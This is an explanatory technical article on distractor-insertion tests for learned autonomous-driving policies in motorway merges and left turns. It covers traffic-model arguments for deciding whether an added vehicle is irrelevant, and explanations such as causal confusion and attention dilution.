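# Testing whether learned driving policies react to irrelevant vehicles in merges and intersections

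## Learned driving policies and the idea of a distractor test

A learned driving policy is a neural network trained on data to turn information about the traffic around a car into a plan for driving that car. Engineers most often train it by imitation, adjusting the network until its output resembles what a human driver, or an expert program in a simulator, did in the same situation. Researchers call the car that the policy drives the ego vehicle.

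A distractor test checks whether a learned driving policy changes its plan in response to an irrelevant vehicle. The tester records the policy's plan for a traffic scene, adds a vehicle that should not change the correct manoeuvre (a distractor vehicle), and records the plan again. This comparison is called an insertion test. For example, suppose a car is about to join a motorway, and another car appears two hundred metres behind the one it has to fit in front of. A competent driver would drive the same way, but a trained network might not, because imitation data record what the driver did but not which surrounding cars the driver was responding to.

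Driving benchmarks often add cars to a scene, but mostly cars that the driving policy should react to. HUGSIM is a simulator that reconstructs real recorded drives. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *LaWanle*, a benchmark of junction turns, that 81% of HUGSIM's scenarios contain inserted vehicles, and that in a quarter of all scenarios one of them heads for a collision with the ego vehicle. They also replayed the human's recorded drive, which cannot react to the inserted cars, and it scored 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them. Those cars are relevant vehicles, meaning that their presence or motion should affect what the ego vehicle does. Adding a distractor, by contrast, should not lower the replay's score.

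### The merge and the left turn

Two scenes make the idea concrete, both with traffic on the right.

In the merge, the ego comes down a ramp and has to enter a main road. It aims for the gap between a lead car, L, and a follower, F. A tester can add a car B behind F, or a car A beyond L. F is the car that makes the merge hard. Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction*, built a planner whose options include "merge-in" and "give-way". They judged safety by two quantities, both measured against the nearest car behind on the main road, which here is F:

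$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{x_{ego} - x_F}{v_F - v_{ego}}, \qquad \text{time gap} = \frac{x_{ego} - x_F}{v_F}$$

Here x is the position along the road and v the speed. The first quantity is the time until F would hit the ego if both held their speeds in the same lane, and the second is the time F needs to cover the present distance between them. If the ego is 30 m ahead of F and drives at 20 m/s while F drives at 25 m/s, the values are 6 s and 1.2 s. Adding B 80 m behind F changes neither value. The planner's cruise control keeps its distance from the car immediately ahead, so A can affect it only through L.

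In the left turn, the ego has to cross the path of an oncoming car. A tester can add another car in one of three places: behind the oncoming car, on an arm of the junction where its path never meets the ego's (for instance, driving away on the road to the right), or on the exit road, well beyond the point where the ego will enter it.

### What each type of policy receives

What "adding a car" amounts to depends on the input, and the inputs differ a good deal.

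A motion forecaster predicts where road users will go but does not drive. Its input is a map and the recent positions, speeds and headings of road users. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studied three forecasters, MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, on traffic recorded by Waymo. It examined the predicted path of the recording car itself, so the output looks much like a plan, but it is still a forecast of what a human would probably do, given as several candidate paths, and no car follows it. A forecaster's reaction to a distractor is therefore evidence about how such networks use other road users, but only indirect evidence about driving.

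An object-level planner receives a similar list of objects, but its output steers a car. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built *PlanT 2.0* for the driving simulator CARLA. The network receives a coarse picture of the road layout and a list of objects, each represented as a box with a position, an orientation and a speed. It outputs points along a path for steering, and timed waypoints over the next two seconds for speed. They chose this design because it makes experiments easier. A tester can add, move or delete an object by editing the list, whereas a controlled change to camera images or laser scans takes a lot of work.

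The list's limited range can affect a distractor test. *PlanT 2.0* takes in objects up to 50 m behind the ego and up to 100 m ahead. In the merge above, B drives 110 m behind the ego, so the policy would appear perfectly robust to B only because B was never in the network's input.

End-to-end planners usually start from raw sensor data. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term for any system trained as a whole, from input to driving output, to produce the final driving action, so their definition also covers *PlanT*. The narrower use, for planners that take camera images, is more helpful here. Many of these planners build their own internal representation of objects and lanes, but to add a car, a tester normally has to paint it into the images of every camera that would capture it, at the right size and behind anything in front of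 it. If the plan then changes, the cause may be the car itself, an artefact of the painting, or the loss of something the car now hides from view.

A text-based language-model planner receives the added car as a sentence. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a template states each car's lane, how far ahead or behind it is, and its velocity, orientation, steering angle and acceleration. The model returns a ranked list of action pairs, each with one action for speed and one for lane. A separate mathematical check discards unsafe pairs, and the planner uses the highest-ranked pair that passes, so a distractor could reorder the ranking without changing what the car does. The template also introduces the cars as "all relevant obstacles", which labels any distractor as relevant. Other planners filter more heavily. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026), a highway planner, includes only the nearest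 vehicles and chooses among five actions (left, right, faster, slower, or no change). If such a filter keeps a fixed number of cars, a distractor close to the ego vehicle can displace a relevant one.

A vision-language-action model takes images and text and outputs driving actions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the input, F is a large model trained on images and language, and H is a component that turns F's internal result into an action. Some systems use one model for the whole task. In others, the large model only guides a conventional planner, which produces the path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) takes images from several cameras, the ego vehicle's recent motion and optional text such as navigation instructions. It writes a short explanation and then produces a path of about six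 seconds. An insertion test on this model has to compare both outputs, because either can change without the other. The path generator also starts from random noise, so two runs on an identical scene can differ, and a tester has to compare any reaction with that variation.

Findings about one type of policy may not hold for another. Gerstenecker and colleagues think most of their findings on *PlanT 2.0* probably transfer to camera-based models in CARLA, because they trace the flaws to the training data and the expert program that produced that data. This argument is reasonable for policies that share the data, but much weaker for a forecaster trained on recorded human traffic or a language model trained mostly on text.

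### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the tester reads the policy's plan for a fixed scene without executing it. For the merge, the tester freezes one moment, reads the plan, then adds B and reads the plan again. In a closed-loop test, the simulator executes the plan, so each new scene depends on what the policy did before. The tester runs the whole merge twice, once with B and once without, and compares the two drives. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one closed-loop benchmark, calls closed-loop testing the more faithful measure of driving quality because real drivers also face the consequences of their own earlier errors.

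Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree badly. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, scores a four-second plan made from a single recorded frame. Gao and colleagues found that 86–95% of the turns planned there by four leading end-to-end models succeed. When six models drove turns themselves in simulators, they passed 36% on average and the best passed 68%, even though the pass rule was looser. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reviews earlier work that attributes the gap to errors that build up, surrounding traffic that does not react, and situations missing from the training data. It also cites a Waymo result that open-loop error tracks closed-loop failures within one family of architectures but not between families. Ranking unlike planners by how much a distractor changes their open-loop plans may therefore be a poor guide to which of them would drive worse.

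When a distractor slightly shifts a plan in an open-loop test, the next plan in closed loop may correct the shift, or the shift may grow. One sensitivity documented in open-loop trials also appeared in closed loop. Gerstenecker and colleagues had found that *PlanT 2.0* reacts to construction cones whether or not they block its lane. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a closed-loop benchmark, then placed a single mailbox on the centreline, clear of the ego's path, and the planner made an extensive evasive manoeuvre. Because the mailbox is static, this result does not establish how the planner treats a distant moving car.

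Small changes in the starting state, unrelated to distractors, can also change closed-loop results. Gao and colleagues started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different states, offset by, for example, half a metre sideways or three degrees of heading. The same model passed from some starts and failed from others on 23–41% of the turns, except for one model, for which the figure was 69%. So if the ego completes a turn without the added car but leaves the road with it, that single pair of runs is weak evidence that the car caused the failure.

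### Three ways to put a number on a reaction

Forecasting research mostly uses minADE, the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of several predicted paths:

$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_{k,t} - p_t \rVert$$

Here p_t is the recorded position at step t, and p̂_{k,t} is the k-th prediction for that position. If three predictions lie on average 2.5, 0.6 and 4.0 m from the recorded path, minADE is 0.6 m. Roelofs and colleagues keep six predictions per model and average the result over horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds. minADE suits forecasting but is awkward for detecting a reaction. For example, if a distractor moves the best prediction from 0.6 m left to 0.6 m right of the recorded path, minADE does not change.

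Plan displacement avoids this by comparing two plans from the same policy, one made with the added vehicle and one without. It is the average distance between the two planned paths. If adding B makes the plan fall short of the original by 1, 2 and 3 m at three successive points, the displacement is 2 m. The calculation doesn't use a recorded path, so it works even though no human drove the scene with B in it.

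A decision flip is a change of discrete choice, such as from merging ahead of F to yielding. Flips are easy to detect in planners that answer in words. *UNCAP* (2025) presents a planner for cars that send each other descriptions in natural language. Its merging prompt requires either "merge" or "no merge" with a brief reason, and includes an instruction not to merge if no descriptions of other cars are available. If a tester adds one slow car far behind to an otherwise empty scene, a model that follows this prompt should switch from "no merge" to "merge". That flip results from the prompt's wording and does not indicate that the model is confused. For a planner that outputs only a path, the tester has to infer the choice, for example from whether the path enters the main road ahead of F or behind it.

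### The expectation and its condition

Roelofs and colleagues formalise this expectation for removing road users. Let X be the scene, Y the correct path of the ego and f the true relation between them, so that f(X) = Y. A change ΔX is non-causal if f(X + ΔX) = f(X) = Y. A model f̂ is robust if f̂(X + ΔX) = f̂(X) for every non-causal change. The definition also applies to adding a car, so a robust model should behave the same when the added car does not change the correct manoeuvre.

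Requiring the same behaviour whenever the correct manoeuvre is the same is a strict standard. Guan and colleagues point out that a car turning left across oncoming traffic may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues, and that more than one of these can be acceptable. A policy that switches from one acceptable choice to another because of a distractor fails the robustness definition, though it may not have driven badly.

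The larger difficulty is establishing that the added car is irrelevant. The human driver drove only one of the two scenes, so the recording cannot show what the driver would have done in the other. The car's position alone does not show that it is irrelevant either, because car A can brake, causing L to brake behind it and the ego's gap to shrink. This is indirect influence, an effect on the ego through another vehicle. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of a queue of five cars in which the first brakes, and they expected their human labellers to mark only the car directly in front as causal.

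B can also be relevant. Arbabi and colleagues penalize their planner when any other vehicle brakes hard, so B matters if it is close behind F and F slows for the merging ego. In the left turn, a car behind the oncoming one is irrelevant only if it leaves open the gap the ego plans to use, and a car stopped just inside the exit road blocks the turn. A policy that changes its plan in any of these cases may be right to do so, so the tester needs an argument, ideally a proof, that a vehicle is irrelevant before counting a reaction to it against the policy.

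## How to establish that an added vehicle should not matter

If a tester treats a relevant added car as irrelevant, the test marks a policy down for driving correctly. This is worse than the opposite error, which wastes a test case. A method for sorting cars therefore has to be most reliable when it labels a car irrelevant. Researchers have used human judgement, the geometry of the scene and the plans of another driving system to decide that a car is irrelevant, and each of these fails on different cars.

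### Human labels

Roelofs and colleagues had human labellers watch 20-second recordings in a 3D viewer and mark every car, cyclist or pedestrian that was causal to the recording car at any moment. The instructions defined a causal agent as one "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way", including agents a driver would adapt to only because of something they were likely to do. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as causal if any one of them marked it. Labellers who were unsure about an agent had to mark it.

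Even with these generous rules, only 13% of agents counted as causal. They were on average 28 m from the recording car, compared with 49 m for all agents. All five labellers agreed on most of the causal agents, but 24% were marked by only one labeller.

That last figure shows how inclusive the rule is, but it also suggests that some causal agents were missed. If each of the five labellers independently has a 20% chance of marking a borderline car, all five will miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

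The labels have a more systematic gap when one car influences the ego vehicle through another. Labellers did not have to trace such chains in ambiguous situations, so they may well have labelled a car like A, ahead of the lead car L, as non-causal. Reacting to such a car is not necessarily a mistake, so the measured reactions may count less against the forecasters.

The labels also describe only the drive that took place. If the recorded driver merged ahead of the follower F, labellers had little reason to mark a car that closed the gap behind F, although a policy that yields to F would need that gap. A car that a tester inserts has no label, so someone would have to judge the edited scene. Human labels therefore suit deletion tests better than insertion tests.

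### Geometry

A formula can be applied to any car, inserted or recorded. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, propose one for auditing end-to-end planners without retraining them. Their reason for turning to physics is that a planner's own reactions cannot show which reactions are justified. If drivers in every training recording happened to slow down near a certain kind of roadside object, the planner may depend on that object as strongly and as consistently as on a real obstacle. Their score for object i is

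$$\rho_i = c_i \cdot \max(\pi_i, \tau_i) \cdot \omega_i, \qquad \tau_i = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{TTC_i}{T_{max}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here c is the planner's confidence in detecting the object. The path overlap π measures how much the object, or its predicted short-term motion, overlaps the corridor in which the ego can drive. The urgency τ rises towards 1 as the time to collision (TTC) falls, and is zero for objects that are static, off the path or moving away from the ego. The class weight ω is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. The audit never flags a reaction to an object whose score is above an upper threshold.

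In the previous section's merge example, F's time to collision is 6 s. With an illustrative T_max of 10 s, F's urgency is 0.4. B, 80 m behind F at the same speed, has a time to collision of 22 s and an urgency of 0. If the corridor extends only forwards from the ego, B's path overlap and score are also 0.

That answer is right if the ego merges well ahead of F. But B also scores 0 at 50 m behind F, where it may close the gap that the ego would use after yielding. The score treats each object separately, so it doesn't account for a gap between two other cars or for A's effect on L.

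The corridor and the confidence factor c also need care. While the ego is still on the ramp, F is in a different lane, so a corridor drawn along the ramp alone would make F irrelevant. The confidence factor is sensible when an auditor is worried about false detections by the planner, but it also lowers the score of a real car that is half hidden. A tester who has inserted a car knows it is there and can set c to 1.

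Some evidence suggests that time to collision is a weak guide by itself. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) turns safe recorded scenes into dangerous ones by changing the behaviour of a single car, and compares rules for choosing that car. Choosing by time to collision produced crashes in 8.0% of scenes, by distance in 9.5%, and at random in 10.0%. The paper's own rule, which also takes into account whether two cars cross or follow each other, reached 11.0%. With 100 scenes, these differences amount to a handful of crashes and do not prove that time to collision is worse than random choice, but they give a tester little reason to rely on it alone.

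### A reference planner

Another option is to measure whether a vehicle changes the plan of a working driving system. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, used Autoware, an open-source system that plans five seconds ahead. For each simulated moment, Autoware planned once on an empty road and once with a single other car present. It also received that car's true path for the next ten seconds from the traffic simulator. The car's relevance was the displacement between the two plans, and anything above zero counted as relevant. A car about to turn out of a side road displaced the plan by 6.1 m, while one that stopped at the junction to let the ego vehicle through displaced it by 0 m.

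Earlier methods removed cars from a full scene instead of adding them to an empty one. Lusvarghi and colleagues show how this fails with the example of an ego vehicle that is waiting for two approaching cars before turning left at a T-junction. If the tester deletes either car, the ego vehicle still waits for the other, so both seem irrelevant. But each car makes the ego vehicle stop when it is added alone to an empty road. Roelofs and colleagues make the same objection to removing road users one at a time, using the example of two pedestrians standing in the car's path.

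The objection is sound if the goal is to rank cars by importance. A distractor test only needs to establish whether adding this car to this scene changes the correct manoeuvre. If one approaching car already forces the ego to wait, and a second will be gone by the time the first has passed, adding the second does not change the correct manoeuvre. The second car is therefore a legitimate distractor in that scene, even though it would be relevant on an otherwise empty road.

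Starting from an empty road also misses effects that depend on other cars. Car A has nobody to slow down if L is absent, and the ego has no reason to yield and no need for the gap in front of B if F is absent. A and B would probably leave the plan unchanged and be judged irrelevant, although either can matter in the full scene. A tester who uses a reference planner should therefore run it on the full scene, with and without the added car.

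In an earlier dataset, people labelled the car that stopped to let the ego through as relevant, whereas Autoware's results mark it as irrelevant. Lusvarghi and colleagues regard the human label as an error. But Autoware had the car's future path, which included the stop. A driver approaching the junction doesn't have this information and may reasonably slow down a little. The two labels differ partly because they assume different information, so a tester has to give the reference planner the same information as the policy under test.

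Flaws in the reference planner affect which cars are judged relevant. An overly cautious planner will cause harmless cars to be classified as relevant, and any planner will miss effects that begin after its plan ends. Lusvarghi and colleagues tested their method at one T-junction without traffic lights, with a speed limit of 50 km/h and no pedestrians or cyclists, so there is no direct evidence of how it performs in a motorway merge. They also trained a fast model to estimate relevance without running Autoware twice. Its typical error is 0.5 m, which is accurate enough to rank cars but not to certify that a car has no effect.

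### Why "behind" and "beyond" differ

Traffic theory offers a firmer argument for some cars. In the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce jams on German motorways, a driver's acceleration is

$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

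The driver's speed is v and the desired speed is v₀. The gap to the car ahead is s, which closes at speed Δv. Five other parameters describe driving style: maximum acceleration a, comfortable braking b, time headway T, minimum gap s₀, and an exponent δ that is usually 4. The desired gap is s*, and the driver brakes harder as the actual gap falls below it.

In the equation, F's acceleration depends only on F's own speed and on the car in front of F, so F drives exactly the same way with or without B behind it, at any distance. The same is true of L. Within the model, this proves that B cannot affect the ego through F or L.

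A is in a different position, because it is the car ahead of L. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a web page that accompanies a traffic simulator, lists a headway of 1.5 s and a minimum gap of 2 m for cars, and gives 0.8–2.5 m/s² as realistic maximum accelerations. Let A and L both drive at 25 m/s, with a = 1.5 m/s². The desired gap is then

$$s^* = 2 + 25 \times 1.5 = 39.5\ \text{m}$$

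and A lowers L's acceleration by a(s*/s)². At 200 m this is about 0.06 m/s², and at 80 m it is 0.37 m/s². If the difference lasted four seconds, L would end up about 0.5 m further back in one case and 2.9 m in the other. A shift of half a metre hardly affects a merge, but three metres can matter if the gap is tight.

A's effect on L depends on A's speed as well as its distance. If A drives 5 m/s slower than L, and comfortable braking is 2 m/s², L's desired gap grows to 75.6 m. A then lowers L's acceleration by 0.21 m/s² at 200 m and by 1.34 m/s² at 80 m. A tester who wants A to be harmless should make it at least as fast as L.

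Indirect influence also takes time to reach the ego. Treiber and colleagues cite measurements of stop-and-go waves that travel against the direction of traffic at about 15 km/h. If such a wave were 200 m ahead, an ego driving towards it at 25 m/s would meet it after roughly seven seconds. Ignoring the wave could therefore produce no visible error in a five-second plan, while a closed-loop run would reach it.

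The proof about B depends on the accuracy of the model, which describes a single lane. *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants* notes that lane changes, unlike car-following, depend on all neighbouring cars. If F's driver wants to move left to make room for the ego, a car in the left lane can prevent it, even if that car is slightly behind F.

People also respond to a merging car before it is in front of them. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) modelled an experiment in which nine pairs of people controlled the speeds of two cars approaching the same merge point (*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*). They describe merging as reciprocal, with each driver reacting to and influencing the other. F's driver may be less willing to brake for the ego when B is close behind, in which case B does affect F. The experiment had only two cars per trial, so it could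 not measure this effect.

### The next gap

B can also matter without influencing F. If the ego yields to F, it has to enter the road behind F, and B determines how much room there is to do so.

Siebinga and colleagues describe "gap acceptance" models, in which a merging driver compares each available gap with a personal minimum. Suppose the ego needs 4 s between two cars and all the cars on the main road drive at 25 m/s.

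- With B 6 s (150 m) behind F, the ego can enter 1.5 s behind F and still be 4.5 s ahead of B, ignoring the lengths of the cars. The correct manoeuvre is the same as without B.
- With B 2 s (50 m) behind F, the ego would have at most a second on each side if it entered in the middle. It has to let B pass too, so B has changed the correct manoeuvre.

In the previous section, B is 80 m, or 3.2 s, behind F. That is too close for B to serve as a distractor if the ego might yield.

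It is often unclear whether the ego might yield. In the same example, the ego is slower than F and only 1.2 s ahead of it. The ego may plan to merge ahead but still need the gap behind F in case F does not make room. If B closes that gap, a careful planner could reasonably commit earlier to merging ahead, or slow down sooner to join behind B. To treat B as irrelevant, a tester has to show either that the ego can comfortably merge ahead of F, or that the gap behind F is long enough even with B there.

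The tester also has to measure the gap when the ego would use it. If B starts 150 m behind F but drives at 30 m/s, it is only 100 m behind after ten seconds. That is 3.3 s at B's speed, so the ego no longer has its 4 s. A car that is irrelevant in a frozen frame can thus become relevant later in a closed-loop run.

### The left turn

The same reasoning applies to a second car behind the oncoming one. If the ego needs 4 s to cross the oncoming lane, a second car 6 s behind the first (about 83 m at 50 km/h) leaves enough time to turn between them, but one 2 s behind (about 28 m) does not. If the ego can safely turn before the first car arrives, the second car does not matter at either distance, provided that the ego will not have to abandon the turn. The turn is simpler than the merge in one respect, because the second car is no longer behind the ego once the ego has left the oncoming lane.

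On the exit road, whether an added car matters depends on how much space it leaves just past the crossing. An ego 5 m long that keeps a gap of 2 m needs 7 m between the edge of the oncoming lane and the last car in the queue. If there are 20 m and the tester extends the queue by one car, which takes up 7 m, the ego still has 13 m and can turn. If there are 10 m, the added car leaves 3 m, and the ego would have to stop with its rear in the oncoming lane, so the correct manoeuvre is to wait.

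A stationary car added at the front of the queue can have the same effect from much further away. Suppose the queue is about to move off and will soon leave enough room for the turn. The added car keeps the queue where it is. With 7 m per car, a queue of eight reaches about 56 m, so a car added nearly 60 m down the exit road can make a correct turn incorrect, even if its own path never comes near the crossing.

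The safest distractor at the junction is a car driving away on an arm that the ego does not use. It does not affect the ego's path or the gaps in oncoming traffic, as long as no car that the ego has to watch is following it.

### Cars close behind the ego

So far B has been harmless whenever the gaps were long enough, but a car directly behind the ego could hit it from behind. Jing and colleagues give two examples of recorded drives that were safe partly because of what the driver behind did. In one, the car behind kept a safe distance from the ego; in the other, it slowed down in time. When the researchers made the first car accelerate and kept the second from braking properly, both scenes ended in rear-end crashes.

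This can happen in the merge as soon as the ego brakes on the ramp. Suppose a car R follows the ego, both at 20 m/s. If both brake equally hard to a standstill and R's driver reacts one second late, R travels 20 m further than the ego, so it needs a gap of at least 20 m. If R is only 15 m behind, the ego has a good reason to brake earlier and more gently.

The Intelligent Driver Model describes how drivers follow the car ahead, not how they should drive, so it cannot justify an ego that ignores R. Siebinga and colleagues note that the following driver is usually responsible for preventing a collision, but the ego still has an interest in avoiding one.

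To decide whether a car behind the ego is far enough back to be irrelevant, the tester should check how hard that car would have to brake if the ego carried out each manoeuvre it might choose. The selection rule in *CounterScene* is reasonable for finding cars that could be made dangerous, but it is of little help here. For a car approaching from behind, the rule requires its recorded path to come within 10 m of the ego's, even if the two cars are there at different times. A car six seconds behind in the same lane soon passes over the spot where the ego was, so a following car can qualify at almost any distance.

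### Courtesy to followers

How much the ego should care about other drivers' braking is partly a choice, and the MOBIL lane-change rule makes the choice explicit. The name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* sets out how the rule judges both the usefulness and the risk of a lane change by the accelerations that would result. *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) gives the condition for changing lanes as

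$$\Delta a_c + p\,(\Delta a_n + \Delta a_o) > a_{th}$$

Each Δa is a car's acceleration after the lane change minus its acceleration before. The subscript c stands for the car that changes lanes, n for its new follower and o for its old one. The politeness factor p sets how much the followers count, and the threshold a_th prevents lane changes with little benefit. A separate safety condition limits how hard the new follower may have to brake, typically to 4 m/s².

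If the ego merges ahead of F, the new follower is F, and B does not appear in the rule. If the ego merges behind F, the new follower is B. The figures below use the same two positions of B as before, with all cars at 25 m/s and the ego 5 m long. When B is 150 m behind F and the ego enters 37.5 m behind F, B's acceleration drops by about 0.1 m/s² under the Intelligent Driver Model. When B is 50 m behind F and the ego enters midway between them, the drop is about 3.7 m/s². With p = 0.5, a threshold of 0.2 m/s² and nobody behind the ego on the ramp, the ego's own gain in acceleration must exceed 0.25 m/s² in the first case and about 2 m/s² in the second. With p = 0, B would affect the decision only through the safety condition.

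MOBIL was designed for optional lane changes, whereas an ego on a ramp eventually has to merge. MOBIL also ignores vehicles behind the immediate follower. Suppose F slows to 20 m/s to let the ego in while B is still driving at 25 m/s. In the Intelligent Driver Model, B's braking term is 0.4 m/s² if B is 150 m behind F and 3.4 m/s² if it is 50 m behind, which is above the 3 m/s² that Jing and colleagues count as hard braking. The closer B could therefore properly count against merging ahead of F in the planner of Arbabi and colleagues, which penalises hard braking by any other vehicle, but not in a planner that follows MOBIL. The tester has to state how much courtesy the correct manoeuvre includes, or place B so far back that the correct manoeuvre is the same regardless.

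### A graded definition

These cases support a definition with three grades. Each grade applies to a particular car in a particular scene for the whole manoeuvre.

An added car is **irrelevant** if it stays out of the ego's path, leaves enough room in every gap the ego may need (including its fallback), and does not noticeably change the motion of any car the ego must respond to. The added car must also not need to brake hard because of anything the ego might reasonably do.

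An added car A is **indirectly relevant** if it affects the ego only by changing how another vehicle L moves. If A changes L's position by half a metre and the ego has ten metres to spare, the tester can count A as irrelevant and report the calculation. If A changes L's position by three metres and the gap is tight, the ego may be right to change its plan.

An added car is **relevant** if it directly takes space, time or a safe option away from the ego vehicle, or if it could hit the ego vehicle during the manoeuvre.

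| Grade | Merge | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | B 6 s behind F and no faster, when the ego needs 4 s | A car driving away on an arm the ego does not use |
| Indirectly relevant | A, 80 m ahead of L and slower than L | A stationary car at the front of a queue on the exit road |
| Relevant | B 2 s behind F, when the ego may have to yield to F | A car at the end of the queue that leaves the ego less than 7 m |

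## Why learned policies react to irrelevant vehicles

An irrelevant car can still change a policy's plan. The network may have learned to associate such cars with braking, or it may give less weight to a relevant car when an extra one is present. The cause can also be outside the network, in the software that turns the surrounding traffic into a list of limited length. Researchers have demonstrated learned associations and effects of list order in working planners. The evidence that crowded scenes weaken attention to relevant cars comes mostly from language models and small artificial tasks.

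### Associations in the training data

Imitation training rewards a network for predicting the expert's actions, whatever clues it uses. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate the risk with two imagined networks of identical design. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well, but the first does so by braking when the light is on. When it controls the car, it drives badly, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. This failure, in which a policy mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for its cause, is called causal confusion.

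A typical symptom is that extra information improves prediction but worsens driving. De Haan and colleagues cite a video game experiment in which one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

The dashboard light is an effect of the driver's braking, whereas a distractor vehicle can share a cause with it. Guo and colleagues include traffic density among the background conditions that influence both the scene and the expert's plan. In an invented example, drivers in the training data yield in 60% of merges on busy roads and 20% on quiet ones, because gaps are shorter on busy roads. A network that measured the gap exactly would gain nothing from the cars behind F, but one that measures it imprecisely predicts the driver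 better if it also uses B, since a car in that position suggests a busy road. When a tester adds B and leaves the gap unchanged, the imprecise network becomes more likely to yield.

*PlanT 2.0* most clearly demonstrates learned associations in a working planner. Gerstenecker and colleagues edited the planner's input and compared the resulting plans. When they moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still planned a swerve, as if the site blocked its own lane. It also changed its path for a site beside the road. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign in the lane, it did not react. The planner had learned a fixed response to cones rather than how to work out which objects were in its way. The researchers blame the small variety of obstacles in CARLA's scenarios.

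In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. *PlanT 2.0* planned to slow down before the parked car had moved, apparently because the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario. The simulator times the manoeuvre according to the ego's speed, so slowing early made the car pull out later than in any training example. When the researchers placed the ego less than 6 m from the car, the planner predicted normal driving at 36 km/h, which would cause a collision.

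Most of these edits moved or removed construction objects or shifted the ego vehicle, rather than adding another vehicle. In the parked-car scenario, the cars were already present and one was about to pull out, so slowing down was not a mistake. The result still suggests an insertion test, in which a tester adds the same row of parked cars to a road where none of them will move and checks whether the planner slows down.

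For camera-based planners, much of the evidence is less direct. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) suggest in *CausalVAD* that a planner may learn to slow down at every intersection because other cars often brake there in the training data. To test this, they falsified the ego's speed rather than adding or removing cars. When they set the speed to zero, the average planning error of a planner called VAD-tiny rose from 0.74 m to 6.94 m. This shows that the planner depends strongly on speed, but its plan should change when the speed reading is zero, so the error does not prove that the dependence is wrong.

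Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, trace part of the problem to the expert's driving. Human drivers drift from the lane centre for reasons absent from the input, such as personal style. A network trained to reproduce that drift may learn to associate it with whatever was nearby, which could include irrelevant cars. The researchers replaced much of the human path in the training targets with lane centrelines, and closed-loop driving improved. That is consistent with their explanation, but cleaner targets could improve driving for other reasons.

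Not everyone accepts the causal account. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that attributes the failures to feedback, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations missing from its training data. It also notes that distractors in demonstrations mislead camera-based robot policies, and that each known kind of causal confusion has needed its own fix or expensive further queries to the expert. The dispute matters less for an open-loop insertion test, because feedback from the policy's own errors cannot explain why the plan changed.

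### Irrelevant road users in a camera-based planner

Guo and colleagues measured reactions to irrelevant road users directly in SparseDrive, a planner that uses six camera images. In 81 recorded frames, they deleted the detected road users one at a time by setting the planner's internal description of each to zero. They compared the plans and used their physics score to classify each road user as relevant or irrelevant.

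Deleting a relevant road user changed the plan by 0.046 on average, on a relative scale, about 9.5 times the 0.005 change from deleting an irrelevant one. The planner therefore depended mostly on the relevant ones. But deleting the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as deleting a typical relevant one. Because this compares the largest of several dozen values with an average, it is evidence of occasional strong reactions, not of a general inability to tell the two groups apart.

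Some of those reactions may have been justified, because the physics score can miss a car that closes the next gap in a merge. Replacing a car's description with zeros could itself disturb the network, since a row of zeros differs from the input the network would receive if the camera had never captured the car.

The researchers ran an insertion test only on a simple artificial planner, which they had programmed to brake for mailboxes everywhere and for billboards in sunny weather. Its reactions to added objects show that the method can find a known flaw, but they don't show how common such flaws are in trained planners.

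### Dilution of attention

Many planners, including *PlanT 2.0*, are transformers, networks that combine information about objects through a mechanism called attention. The network gives each object i a score s, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Each object also has a value vector, a list of numbers that carries information about it. The attention step outputs the average of these vectors, weighted by w.

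Because the total weight is fixed, every added object takes some weight from the others. Suppose one relevant car has a score of 3 and each of n distractors has a score of 0. Since e³ is about 20.1, the relevant car's weight is

$$w = \frac{20.1}{20.1 + n}$$

The weight on the relevant car falls from 0.80 with 5 distractors to 0.50 with 20. Adding only a sixth distractor lowers it to 0.77. To keep a weight of 0.80 among 20 distractors, the relevant car would need a score of about 4.4.

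*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that dilution is unavoidable if the scores stay within fixed bounds, because every weight must then shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. In the paper's experiment, a small network was trained to report a feature of the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention became increasingly even on larger sets.

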